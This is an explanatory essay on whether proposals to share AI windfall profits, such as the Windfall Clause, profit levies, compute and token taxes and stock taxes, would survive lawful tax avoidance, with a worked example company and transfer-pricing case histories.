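# Would plans to share AI windfalls survive tax avoidance?

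## What the plans propose and how tax is avoided

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to do nearly all economically valuable work. If companies build and use it, wages would stop being the main way people receive income, and the owners of the machines would collect most of what the economy produces. Capital can become more concentrated than labour because each person has only one brain to hire out but can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to heirs. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reports Gini coefficients for the United States, which measure inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). The coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for ownership of publicly traded shares. Ownership of technology start-ups is even more concentrated.

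A windfall is profit, or a gain in wealth, from transformative AI far beyond what was needed to induce the investment. Present tax systems would tax it poorly because they rely heavily on workers. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. Human consumption, the other main tax base, may erode as well, according to Brookings' *Public finance in the age of AI*. These weaknesses have prompted many plans to share the windfall, some of them from inside the industry. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has told billionaires that if they do not back a good tax they will get a bad one "designed by a mob", according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026).

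The plans fall into five groups. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies voluntarily make a binding promise to donate part of any extreme future profit. A levy on exceptional profits is roughly a compulsory version of this, in which the government takes a high share of whatever a company earns above a set return.

A compute tax is charged on AI computing power or hardware, and a token tax on the units of text or data that a model processes, or on their sale. Neither depends on profit. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that a bill Representative Greg Casar introduced in August 2026 would tie the token tax rate to the unemployment rate.

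Other plans tax the owners. Senator Ron Wyden would tax the yearly rise in the value of very rich people's traded shares, and Senator Elizabeth Warren would tax their wealth itself. Finally, a stock tax is charged to a company based on its shares and paid in shares. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of summer 2026 would move 50% of the stock of the biggest AI companies into a public fund. In *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) estimate that the fund would start with around $7 trillion and pay a first yearly dividend of around $1,000 to every American.

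### Where tax falls on a dollar of windfall

Suppose a customer pays an AI company one dollar for work that an employee used to do. What a tax applies to is called its tax base, and the dollar passes through several tax bases before it reaches the company's owner. Sales tax or value-added tax may apply to the payment itself, and so would a token tax. Part of the dollar goes to wages, on which the staff pay income and payroll tax. Another part goes to electricity, chips and buildings, where compute taxes would apply.

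The US federal government charges corporate income tax on the profit that remains, at a rate of 21%, down from 35% before a 2017 law. A company that spends more than it earns owes none of this tax, which is why OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't pay it, as Ramzanali points out. The Windfall Clause and the levy on exceptional profits also depend on profit, so a company whose accounts show none would owe nothing under either, however highly investors value it.

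After tax, the company can pay the money to shareholders as a dividend, on which they owe income tax, or keep it, which makes the shares more valuable. The share price also reflects profits that investors expect as far as ten years ahead, so an owner's wealth can rise by several dollars for each dollar the company has earned. US law does not treat that rise, an unrealised gain, as income. If the owner sells, she pays tax on the gain at a lower rate than the one on wages. If she dies holding the shares, a rule called the step-up at death resets her heir's purchase price to the value on that day, and nobody pays income tax on the earlier gain, though an estate tax may still apply. While she holds the shares, she can live on loans and pay tax on that money only when she buys things with it.

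The sums involved are large enough to affect a national budget. *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, by Gordon and Patel, describes forecasts by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner in which US federal debt keeps rising as a share of GDP in every scenario, even the one where AI destroys jobs and the savings go to the richest people. If those gains were taxed at ordinary rates, debt would fall below its present share of GDP.

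Companies and owners can avoid tax at several points along this path. A company can shrink its measured profit, most simply by buying equipment whose cost it may deduct at once. It can shift profit abroad by setting the prices that its subsidiaries charge each other (transfer pricing), or through licences and loans between them. An owner can avoid tax on gains by never selling her shares, and can borrow against them for cash, because a loan is not income. Where a tax depends on an appraisal, she can press for a low one. A person or company can also move to a country that does not levy the tax.

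### Avoidance and evasion

All of these can be lawful. Tax avoidance means lawfully reducing one's tax, while evasion means breaking the law to do so. In *Tax Havens*, a study for the US Congress, Gravelle (2022) gives the example of a company that avoids tax by building a factory in a low-tax country and a citizen who evades it by hiding interest from a secret Caribbean bank account.

Transfer pricing falls in the wide grey area between avoidance and evasion. A parent company may sell something cheaply to its own low-tax subsidiary and buy it back at a high price, though it is supposed to use the prices that unrelated companies would agree on. Often no unrelated companies have ever traded the same thing, so the tax authority cannot show what the right price was, and the company's price stands. Some would call this evasion that nobody can prove, but economists generally call it avoidance.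 Tax Policy Center's *Tax Cheats, Dodgers, Avoiders, And Evaders* sets out the rule they follow, that anything the authority cannot successfully challenge is legal.

Courts sometimes reject clever tax arrangements. The American judge Learned Hand wrote that anyone may "so arrange his affairs that his taxes shall be as low as possible". Tax lawyers have quoted the line ever since and, according to Fuller's *The Intent to Avoid Tax*, usually add that the taxpayer in that case lost. Hand read the statute in the light of its purpose, and the Supreme Court agreed that a transaction presented as a corporate reorganisation was in substance a distribution to the shareholder.

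The remedy mostly depends on whether the problem is evasion or avoidance. Evasion is often a problem of missing information, as Gravelle observes, so reporting rules and better enforcement help. Avoidance more likely calls for a change in the law, because extra auditors cannot collect tax that is not owed, and a badly defined tax base will lose revenue even if everyone is honest. The same is true of a private contract such as the Windfall Clause, because the signatory's lawyers will read its definition of profit as closely as they read the tax code.

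### Normal return and rent

Economists split profit in two. The normal return is what an investor needs in order to invest at all, given the wait and the risk. Economic rent is whatever she earns above it. With a normal return of 10%:

- Spend $100 and get back $110: $10 of normal return, no rent.
- Spend $100 and get back $150: $10 of normal return, $40 of rent.

A 50% tax on all profit leaves the investor $5 from the $110 project. She needs $10, so she does not build it. The $150 project leaves her $25, so she builds that one. If the 50% tax applies only to rent, the profit above the $10 she needs, she owes nothing on the $110 project and $20 on the $150 project, and she builds both. This is why taxing windfalls, which are very large rents, is attractive.

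The 10% line between normal and excess returns is only a common approximation, and Tax Foundation (2024), a centre-right research group wary of higher corporate taxes, warns that not everything above it is pure rent. In its ranking, investment reacts most to taxes on normal returns, less to taxes on extra returns from risk and innovation, and least to taxes on extra returns from market power. According to the OECD paper *Distinguishing between normal and excess returns for tax policy*, there is no clear definition of a normal return. Some analysts use the yield on a ten-year government bond, but many others think the figure should include something for risk.

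Because AI investment is risky, a high profit at one laboratory may only make up for losses at others. Imagine an investor who puts $100 into each of ten laboratories. Nine fail and the tenth returns $1,100. Across all ten she has made 10%, a normal return. But the successful laboratory alone shows a profit of $1,000 on $100, and the $990 above a normal return looks like rent. A levy that took a large part of the $990 and gave no relief for the nine failures would have made the whole venture a bad bet from the start. This argument weakens as returns grow, because the risk of failure cannot plausibly explain very large ones, but the threshold of a levy on exceptional profits still needs to be justified.

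### An invented company

One made-up company makes it possible to compare the designs in money. Its figures are illustrations and not estimates of any real firm.

| One year of the example company | $ trillion |
|---|---|
| Sales | 4.0 |
| Running costs | 2.0 |
| Depreciation of data centres | 0.6 |
| Spending on new data centres | 1.2 |
| Invested capital | 3.0 |
| Market value, start of year | 15.0 |
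| Market value, end of year | 20.0 |
| Founder's 10% holding, start of year | 1.5 |
| Founder's 10% holding, end of year | 2.0 |

The company correctly reports two different profits. The accounts for shareholders spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life, and this year's share of that cost is called depreciation. Book profit is therefore 4 − 2 − 0.6 = $1.4 trillion. For tax, US law allows an immediate write-off, which lets the company deduct the whole cost of equipment in the year it buys it. A 2025 law made this permanent. Assume that all $1.2 trillion of new spending qualifies and that the company has already deducted the full cost of its earlier centres. Taxable profit is then 4 − 2 − 1.2 = $0.8 trillion.

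If all profit is booked in the United States, the federal tax at 21% is $168 billion. The effective tax rate is tax paid divided by income, so it depends on which measure of income is used. Here it is 21% of taxable profit but 12% of book profit. Some real companies have rates even further below 21%. For 2025, Ramzanali cites 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon. A company that owes 21% of its taxable profit can have a 1.4% rate only if it uses tax credits or if the rate is calculated on a larger measure of profit.

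If the same 21% rate applied to book profit instead, it would raise $294 billion, or $126 billion more. The write-off only postpones the extra tax, because the company cannot deduct the same data centre twice. But a company that spends more on new centres every year gets new deductions to replace the old ones, so it can keep postponing the tax for as long as the boom lasts.

The size of the rent depends on the normal return allowed. At 10% on $3 trillion of invested capital, the normal return is $0.3 trillion, which leaves $1.1 trillion of the book profit as rent. At a bond-like 4%, the rent is $1.28 trillion, so the choice of rate changes the tax base by $180 billion.

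The founder's 10% holding has grown by $0.5 trillion, but she owes no income tax on the gain because she has sold no shares. An economist who counts the gain as income would put her effective tax rate on it at zero, while a tax lawyer would say that she has no income from the shares, so there is no rate to calculate. Her gain is more than half the company's taxable profit, and shareholders as a group are $5 trillion richer.

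### When a design survives

A plan survives if it still collects most of the intended money after payers have lawfully rearranged their affairs. Suppose a plan is meant to raise 20% of the example company's book profit, or $280 billion. If the drafting lets the company pay the same 20% on its taxable profit instead, the plan raises $160 billion, or 57% of the target, and narrowly survives. If the company can also legally book half of that taxable profit beyond the plan's reach, the plan raises $80 billion, or 29% of the target, and fails.

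The revenue target has to be set first, or any plan could pass by aiming low. The test suits only plans whose purpose is to collect revenue. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that governments may also tax AI to discourage harm or to pay for oversight of the industry. A charge on data-centre water has worked if companies use less water and so pay less, but a windfall plan gains nothing when companies pay less.

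A plan that collects all the tax it aims for can still do damage if it stops the investment that produces the windfall. Gordon and Patel see this conflict between raising revenue and protecting investment in each of the leading proposals. They argue that a compute tax discourages the training that makes models better, while a token tax falls on productive and wasteful uses alike, and its cost can spread through the economy. A tax that hit only genuine windfalls would not deter investment, but they doubt that the present system could easily collect it and warn that serious money could take years to arrive. Senator Mike Rounds says that if AI is taxed, "it goes elsewhere". Tax Foundation analysts quoted by Leddy expect much the same if Congress withdraws the write-off for data centres in the United States. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, though no supporter of AI taxes, thinks companies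 will build the centres without any subsidy.

The write-off shows how the two judgements can differ. It cut the example company's tax by $126 billion, but it also keeps the tax from affecting the decision to build. If the company spends $100 on a project that only just earns the required 10%, the deduction saves $21 in tax, so the company has put in $79 of its own. A year later the project returns $110, the government takes $23.10, and the company keeps $86.90, which is exactly 10% more than $79. In effect, the tax collects a share of the rent.

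That result depends on the company using its own money. If it borrows the $100 at 10% and deducts the interest as well, the same break-even project leaves it $2.10 ahead, all of it from the tax system. Wamhoff and colleagues note that even many supporters of immediate write-off accept that combining it with nearly unlimited interest deductions encourages serious tax sheltering.

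## Deciding which profit counts: the Windfall Clause and company accounts

In the online discussion *FHI Report*, readers of the Windfall Clause proposal traced its idea to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. O'Keefe and colleagues turned the idea into a contract in 2020. They named no signatory, and no major AI company appears to have signed one since. Their design still matters because every plan that takes a share of AI profit must define profit, and that definition can largely determine what the plan collects.

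### What the Clause would collect

A company that signs the clause owes nothing until its yearly profit passes 0.1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. It then gives away a rising share of its profit above that point, much as income tax bands work. O'Keefe and colleagues measured profit against the world economy because a sum that looks enormous today could look ordinary in a much larger economy. They offered these rates only as an illustration.

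| Profit as a share of gross world product | In dollars, if gross world product is $120 trillion | Share of that slice the company gives away |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | up to $0.12 trillion | 0% |
| 0.1–1% | $0.12–1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1–10% | $1.2–12 trillion | 20% |
| 10–100% | above $12 trillion | 50% |

The early payments are deliberately small, with a 1% rate that is roughly what a typical Fortune 500 company already donates. Paying it gets everyone used to the arrangement and makes it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant to be bound. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only Saudi Aramco earned enough to fall in the 1% band. Apple's 2018 profit was about 0.06% of gross world product, and they found no company in history that would have reached the 20% band.

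The example company reaches the 20% band if the clause counts book profit, but not if it counts taxable profit. On its book profit of $1.4 trillion, it owes nothing for the first $0.12 trillion, $10.8 billion for the next $1.08 trillion, and $40 billion for the last $0.2 trillion, a total of $50.8 billion. Its taxable profit of $0.8 trillion stays within the 1% band, so on that measure it owes $6.8 billion. Taxable profit is 43% lower than book profit, but the payment is 87% lower. If the plan was meant to raise $50.8 billion, it has failed, though the company has broken no rule. Even the larger payment is only about 1% of the $5 trillion that shareholders gained that year.

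The money would go to the other party to the contract, which O'Keefe and colleagues call the distributor. They sketched three possible distributors: a fund whose expert managers pay for projects that improve lives anywhere, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and a group of teams using AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals. All three would spend worldwide, whereas a national tax would mostly benefit the country that levied it. This was one of their main reasons for wanting a promise as well as a tax.

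A company might sign the Windfall Clause to win goodwill from customers, to recruit staff who care about social responsibility, and to lower the risk that a government taxes it heavily or seizes it. The Windfall Clause report cites research in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. It also estimates that the cost of signing is low. Its example is a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, which would then owe $488 billion a year. After allowing for the long wait and the low odds, the report puts the cost of signing in 2019 at about $650 million. It takes 10% off for each year of delay; the usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.1 billion.

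The same calculation now gives the company a reason not to sign. If it has a one-in-five chance of reaching those profits in five years, the expected cost of signing is around $670 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this and called their project time-sensitive.

### How measured profit shrinks

The Windfall Clause defines profit as "income before income taxes", which in practice means the profit in a company's accounts for shareholders. As Wamhoff and Gardner (2026) point out in *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes*, companies work hard to show the tax authority a small profit but have a strong incentive not to understate the profit that investors see.

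That protection weakens once the contract makes room for reinvestment. In a note, O'Keefe and colleagues expected that signatories would need accounting rules that let them reinvest prudently without a penalty. The simplest such rule, the immediate write-off, brings the example company's measured profit back to $0.8 trillion. If the company then spends $1.88 trillion on data centres instead of $1.2 trillion, its measured profit falls to $0.12 trillion and it owes nothing. It can do the same every year, growing larger and making its owners richer without ever showing a profit large enough to trigger the Clause.

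Research also reduces book profit, because accounting rules count it as a cost in the year the company spends the money. If training new models counts as research, spending an extra $0.2 trillion on it cuts the example company's book profit to $1.2 trillion and eliminates the $40 billion due at the 20% rate. The tax rules for research have changed more than the accounting rules. A 2017 law made companies spread their research deductions over five years, and the 2025 law restored the immediate deduction and in effect let companies take their remaining deductions at once.

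Pay in shares costs the company no cash but counts as an expense in both sets of accounts. When staff use their options to buy shares cheaply, the company's tax accounts deduct their gain, which in a boom can far exceed the cost it reported to investors. Suppose the example company's staff gain $0.3 trillion this way, equal to 1.5% of its value at the end of the year. Its taxable profit drops to $0.5 trillion and its Clause payment to $3.8 billion. The windfall itself caused this deduction by raising the share price.

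Past losses can reduce taxable profit just as much. US law lets a company carry them forward indefinitely to offset up to 80% of a later year's taxable income. If the example company had $0.64 trillion of old losses, its taxable profit would be $0.16 trillion and it would owe $0.4 billion under the Clause. Some allowance for losses is fair, as the case of the investor in ten laboratories showed. But the 2020 schedule treats each year separately and makes no allowance for losses, which gives a signatory a good argument for adding a generous one.

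The bands also apply to each company separately, so two companies with book profits of $0.7 trillion each would owe $11.6 billion between them, and twelve companies sharing the same total equally would owe nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues address this by binding the parent company and counting the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earn them. This works well against restructuring that happens only on paper and blocks the simplest ways of moving profit abroad. It works less well if the company hands part of the business to its shareholders as a separate company, unless the contract also binds that new company.

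They also considered an outright sale. If a signatory sells its AI to a company that has not signed, the price counts as profit and the Clause takes its share, so shareholders gain nothing by selling. Their example assumes that the Clause takes the same share of the sale price as of future profits. But under the banded schedule, a $1 trillion sale in a year with little other profit would fall entirely in the 1% band, even if the buyer later earned profits that would have put the seller in the 20% band. Early sales pose the greatest risk because a fair price for an uncertain technology can be low.

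Payments to insiders and partners count as costs, so they reduce the profit that the Clause covers. A $0.2 trillion bonus to the founder would cut the Clause payment by $40 billion, but she would owe around $74 billion in federal income tax on it. Paying an outside cloud business more for computing power would work better if the same investors own a large part of that business, because the profit would go to a company that never signed the Clause. A rule about subsidiaries would not cover an independent supplier, so the contract would need a separate test of whether the price was fair.

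New investors might avoid a company that has promised away profits from its best years, so a Clause could claim only the profits belonging to shares that existed when the company signed. This could create a further gap, which a former equity analyst described in the *FHI Report* discussion. If a company has 80 shares at signing and later sells 10 more, the top rate falls from 50% to 44.4% of profit. After several rounds of funding and years of paying staff in new shares, the old shares might be 1% of the total, and the company could then buy those back.

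### Tax on the donation

A payment under the Clause is a gift, which changes the company's tax bill. US law lets a corporation deduct charitable gifts only up to 10% of its taxable income. Under a 2025 law, from 2026 a corporation also cannot deduct the first part of its gifts, up to 1% of taxable income.

The example company has $800 billion of taxable profit, so it can deduct the part of its gifts between $8 billion and $80 billion. If it owes the $50.8 billion payment, it deducts $42.8 billion and saves $9 billion in tax. The payment then costs it $41.8 billion after tax, and the Treasury bears the rest. If it owes only $6.8 billion, the gift is below the $8 billion floor and saves no tax.

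At higher profits, the cap limits the deduction. A company with $6 trillion of profit on both measures would owe $971 billion under the Clause but could deduct only $540 billion that year, the part between the $60 billion floor and the $600 billion cap. It could carry the excess forward for five years, but this would help little if its profits stayed high enough to hit the cap every year. On each further dollar of profit, it would owe about 19 cents in federal tax, since the cap rises a little with profit, and 20 cents under the Clause. In the Clause's 50% band, the total would be about 69 cents.

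This also worried the former equity analyst in the *FHI Report* discussion, who gave the example of a project earning 20% before tax. If corporate tax took about 25% of the profit and the Clause took 50%, the return would fall to 5%, too low for most investors. The post's author agreed that the Clause would discourage some innovation but thought the benefits probably outweighed this. O’Keefe and colleagues also suggested letting a signatory ask an independent body to cancel some of the Clause payment if a well-designed global tax took its place.

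The company would get a charitable deduction only if the trust qualified as a charity, and *The Windfall Clause* leaves open whether a trust for all humanity would. The contract also has to specify whether profit is measured before or after the gift. A donation is an expense in the accounts, so if the contract lets the example company subtract it first, the payment falls from $50.8 billion to $42.3 billion.

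### Companies that report losses

Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026, which it published before its stock-market listing, show how much measures of profit can differ. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and a net loss of $23.3 billion. The company's preferred measure, which excludes share-based pay and the cost of matching its employees' donations, shows a profit of 15% of revenue.

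| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.0 |
| Adjusted operating profit | about 2.6 |
| Operating loss | −0.6 |
| Net loss without the revaluation of notes and similar items | about −1.4 |
| Net loss | −23.3 |

The largest gap comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As the company's value rises, those shares are worth more, so the company records a bigger debt and books the increase as a loss. The research firm Sacra puts this and similar revaluations at $21.9 billion for the quarter. Over nine months, the accounting adjustment made up $94 billion of a $104 billion net loss, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The charge takes no cash out of the company, and none of this suggests avoidance.

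If the Clause used income before taxes without correction, a signatory would pay less as it became more valuable. If the example company had issued notes worth $0.6 trillion at the start of the year, and their value rose by a third along with its shares, it would book a loss of $0.2 trillion and its Clause payment would fall by $40 billion.

Anthropic put its donation programme at $2 billion for the quarter. Without it, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion instead of a loss. Anthropic mainly blamed the loss on computing power bought at short notice, which costs far more than power under long contracts. It has now committed about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Rented computing power counts as a cost in the year the company uses it, so it reduces both book profit and taxable profit.

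OpenAI is further from a profit. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* puts OpenAI's second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion and its operating loss at $12.3 billion. Neither company would owe anything under the illustrative schedule even if all its revenue were profit. Four quarters like Anthropic's third would bring in $68 billion, well below the $120 billion threshold.

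### Delayed tax and lost tax

The large technology companies that pay for much of the AI boom do report profits, but the federal government taxes them lightly. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a left-leaning research group, compares a company's current federal tax with 21% of the US profit it reports to shareholders and calls the difference a tax break. ITEP's *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026) puts Microsoft's tax break for 2025 at $18.7 billion, Alphabet's at $18.4 billion, Amazon's at $17.4 billion, Meta's at $13.7 billion and Nvidia's at $6.8 billion. JPMorgan Chase is the sixth company. Across 706 large corporations, the average rate was 10.4% on $1.88 trillion of US profit, according to ITEP's *Corporate America Paid Less Than Ever in 2025* (2026).

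These figures combine tax that companies have put off with tax they will never pay. Wamhoff and Gardner break down the savings of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla, which together paid tax at a rate of 4.9% and saved $51 billion in 2025. The items in their breakdown add up to slightly more than $51 billion because other rules raised the companies' tax.

| Source of the saving, four companies, 2025 | $ billion | Delayed or permanent |
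|---|---|---|
| Faster write-off of equipment | 15.3 | Delayed |
| Catch-up deductions for past research | 13.8 | Delayed |
| Stock options | 9.7 | Permanent |
| Research tax credit | 8.8 | Permanent |
| Lower rate on income from patents and similar assets used in sales abroad | 4.5 | Permanent |
| Past losses | 0.2 | Relief for earlier losses |

The catch-up deductions belong with delayed tax because the companies would otherwise have claimed the same research costs over the following years. So a little over half of the savings are delayed tax. The four companies reported $315 billion of US profit (Gardner 2026, *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes*). If all the delayed tax came due, their tax rate would rise from 4.9% to about 14%, still a third below the official rate. The government recovers some of the permanent savings, because staff generally owe income tax on the option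 gains that their employer deducts.

Delaying tax also costs the government money, and Wamhoff and Gardner compare it to giving the company an interest-free loan. The write-off delayed $126 billion of the example company's federal tax. At 4% interest, a ten-year delay is worth about $41 billion, or a third of the delayed tax.

When the company stops expanding, taxable profit can overtake book profit. In a later year with the same sales and running costs, $0.8 trillion of depreciation and only $0.2 trillion of new spending, book profit would be $1.2 trillion and taxable profit $1.8 trillion. The Clause would collect $10.8 billion if it used book profit and $130.8 billion if it used taxable profit. So a profit measure that allows immediate write-offs can collect more in the end, if the promise is still in force and the company does not bring forward its next round of building.

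Defenders of write-offs say the purpose is to delay tax. They judge a tax by its marginal effective rate, which is the tax on the next project rather than on all profit. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* uses the same measure. A write-off cuts that rate to zero for a self-funded project that only breaks even, as the earlier $100 example showed. Wamhoff and Gardner think the break more likely rewards investments that companies would have made anyway. Both can be right about a windfall. Even without the deduction, a company would build a data centre that earns several times its cost, but it might not build one that barely breaks even.

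But the Clause's rising rates undo this result. Suppose the company spends $100 in a year when its profit is in the 1% band. The deduction saves it $1 under the Clause, so it has put in $99. The next year it is in the 20% band and the project returns $110. The company owes $22 under the Clause and keeps $88, so a project that should have broken even loses money. If the company had been in the 20% band both years, it would have put in $80 and got back $88, exactly the 10% return it needed. A write-off therefore protects investment only if the rate stays the same from year to year, which is a reason to prefer a single rate, or an average over several years, to steep yearly bands.

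Congress has already tried taxing book profit. The corporate alternative minimum tax, passed in 2022, sets a floor of 15% of the profit that the largest companies report to shareholders. The floor would be $210 billion on the example company's full book profit, $42 billion more than its ordinary bill of $168 billion. But the law lets companies deduct their fast write-offs when they calculate the floor. That lowers it to 15% of $0.8 trillion, or $120 billion, so the company owes nothing extra. The tax can still reduce what companies save from other tax breaks. Meta said the minimum tax would cut its savings from the 2025 law by about $16 billion, but Wamhoff and Gardner say a Treasury proposal to exempt the catch-up research deductions may give most of that back.

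The better starting point for a Clause is therefore consolidated book profit before the gift itself, excluding revaluations of the company's own notes and adding back share-based pay. Ordinary depreciation would stay, and averaging profit over several years would treat losses more fairly than letting a single bad year cancel the duty. The drafters would still have to police research spending and prices paid to friendly suppliers. O'Keefe and colleagues thought a schedule based on the company's stock-market value was especially promising, because managers cannot easily push that value down without angering shareholders. But a company might then have to pay in a year when it made no profit.

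## Finding where the profit is booked: transfer pricing and minimum taxes

A promise such as the Windfall Clause can cover a company's worldwide profit, whichever subsidiary earned it. A national tax mostly reaches profit booked in that country, and a multinational has a good deal of control over where it books its profit.

### Moving an AI model abroad

Suppose the example company's American parent develops the model and also owns a subsidiary in a country that taxes profit at 5%. The parent can move future profit there in four steps:

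1. It trains an early version, before anyone knows whether the model will make money.
2. It sells the subsidiary the right to exploit the model outside the United States. The subsidiary makes a "buy-in" payment for the existing technology and then pays a share of later research costs.
3. The model succeeds. Sales companies in France, Japan and Brazil sign up customers and pay the subsidiary a licence fee, which they deduct from their own profit.
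4. The subsidiary, which may have a small staff, collects most of the profit from outside the United States and pays 5% on it.

Under the arm's-length rule, each payment has to match the price that unrelated companies would agree on. No AI company sells outsiders the exclusive rights to its best model for half the world, so there is no comparable price to copy. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models is perhaps the nearest example, but it came with a large investment and computing contracts, so it doesn't show what the model alone would sell for.

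Officials therefore have to estimate the value from profit forecasts, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions. An investor who wants a 13% annual return would pay $118 billion today for $400 billion in ten years' time, while one who wants 18% would pay $76 billion.

Even a fair price can leave a windfall plan with almost nothing. Suppose the parent sells rights that have a 2% chance of earning $400 billion a year for ten years and a 98% chance of earning nothing. Ignoring the wait and the research costs, the fair price is 2% of $4 trillion, or $80 billion, and the parent pays 21% tax on it, or $16.8 billion. Without the sale, the US Treasury would have had a 2% chance of collecting $840 billion, which is also worth $16.8 billion, so on average it loses nothing. But if the model succeeds, which is the only case with a windfall to share, the Treasury has $16.8 billion instead of $840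 billion.

Since 1986, US law has partly addressed this by requiring the price of such rights to be "commensurate with the income" they produce. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can raise the price afterwards if the subsidiary earns far more than forecast, unless the difference is due to extraordinary events that the company could not reasonably have anticipated. A company that unexpectedly developed transformative AI would presumably claim this exception.

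### How valuation disputes end

Amazon moved the European rights to its technology to Luxembourg in 2005 for a buy-in payment of about $255 million. The IRS argued that the payment should have been roughly $3.5 billion. The US Tax Court mostly sided with Amazon in 2017, and an appeals court agreed in 2019. The judges objected that the IRS had in effect valued the whole European business, including assets that the rules at the time did not count toward the buy-in.

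By then the government had rewritten the rules so that the IRS could value the profits a buyer expected to make. Facebook's case tested the new rules. In 2010 Facebook sold an Irish subsidiary the rights to its business outside the United States and Canada, and valued the buy-in at $6.3 billion, while the IRS valued it at $19.9 billion. In May 2025, fifteen years after the sale, the Tax Court accepted the IRS's method but rejected several of its inputs. It arrived at about $7.8 billion, which gave the IRS only around a tenth of the increase it sought.

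In 2023, nineteen years after the first tax year at issue, Microsoft disclosed that the IRS wanted another $28.9 billion in tax for 2004 to 2013, before penalties and interest. The dispute concerns how the company divided its profit among countries. Microsoft contests the bill and says taxes it has already paid under the 2017 tax law could reduce it by up to $10 billion.

The European Commission did better against Apple. In 2016 it ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion because it found that Irish tax rulings had given Apple an illegal subsidy. Apple's Irish companies had assigned most of their profit to "head offices" that had no staff and paid tax nowhere. A lower EU court overturned the order in 2020, but the Court of Justice restored it in 2024, twenty-one years after the first tax year in dispute.

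Four disputes are too few to prove a pattern, but they suggest that the kind of evidence a government needs affects its chances. The Commission could point to an office with nobody in it, while the IRS had the much harder task of showing that a forecast made years earlier was wrong. A well-advised AI company would give its subsidiary real staff and keep careful records of how modest its forecasts were. Even a government that eventually won, with interest, would not have the disputed tax to share out in the years when people were losing their jobs.

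### How much profit moves

*The Missing Profits of Nations* (2023), by Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman, gives the best-known estimate of profit shifting. They compared profit per dollar of wages at foreign-owned and local companies. In high-tax countries, foreign-owned companies were somewhat less profitable than local ones, while in tax havens they were many times more profitable. Treating the excess in havens as shifted profit, they estimated that multinationals shifted 36% of the profit they made outside their home countries in 2015, or more than $600 billion. American companies shifted about twice as much as others relative to their foreign earnings. Wier and Zucman later put the 2019 figure at 37%, or nearly $1 trillion.

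People often quote this number without saying what it is a percentage of. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* gives it as around 40% of global corporate profits. But the estimate leaves out purely domestic companies and the profits that multinationals make in their home countries, so the share of all corporate profit is much smaller.

Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson raised a more serious problem with the American data. If an Irish subsidiary earns $100 and a Dutch holding company owns it, both may report the $100, so adding up the reports gives $200. Some income earned elsewhere also appears to belong to the holding company's country. Correcting for this cut one estimate of the US revenue lost to profit shifting from 30–45% of corporate tax receipts to 4–8%. The economist Kimberly Clausing replied that other data still showed a large loss. The correction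 matters less for Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, who worked mainly from operating profit, which leaves out income from owning other companies.

Studies of individual subsidiaries usually find less shifting too. In a 2014 review, Dhammika Dharmapala considered it typical to find that a subsidiary reports about 8% more profit when its tax rate is 10 percentage points lower. These averages can hide a few very large companies that do most of the shifting, and company databases often have gaps in the countries that matter most.

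Studies of effective tax rates also differ on how much profit shifting matters. Scott Dyreng and three co-authors found in 2017 that the cash tax rates of listed US companies had fallen by about 10 percentage points in 25 years. Rates fell about as much for purely domestic companies as for multinationals, so profit shifting cannot have been the main cause. Thomas Wright and Zucman found that the tax rate US multinationals outside the oil industry paid on their foreign profits fell from about 35% in the mid-1990s to about 20%, and attributed roughly half of the drop to tax havens. The two results are compatible because foreign profits are only part of a multinational's income and Congress was also cutting taxes at home.

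Parker (2025), in *Tax News & Views International Weekly*, describes a more recent OECD report that found signs of less avoidance and an end to the long fall in corporate tax rates.

Suppose half of the example company's $0.8 trillion taxable profit comes from customers abroad. If it shifts 36% of that half ($144 billion) to a country with a 5% tax rate, it saves $23 billion a year compared with paying 21%. If it shifts the whole half, it saves $64 billion. The larger figure is pessimistic for an ordinary company, but not for one whose main asset is a file that any subsidiary can own.

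### The 15% floor

The global minimum tax (Pillar Two) makes it less important to win these disputes. It applies to groups with yearly revenue above €750 million and aims to make them pay at least 15% in every country where they book profit. If a subsidiary has paid 5%, some government collects the other 10%. The subsidiary's country can collect it first, through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, the parent company's country can collect under the "income inclusion rule". If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect under the "undertaxed profits rule".

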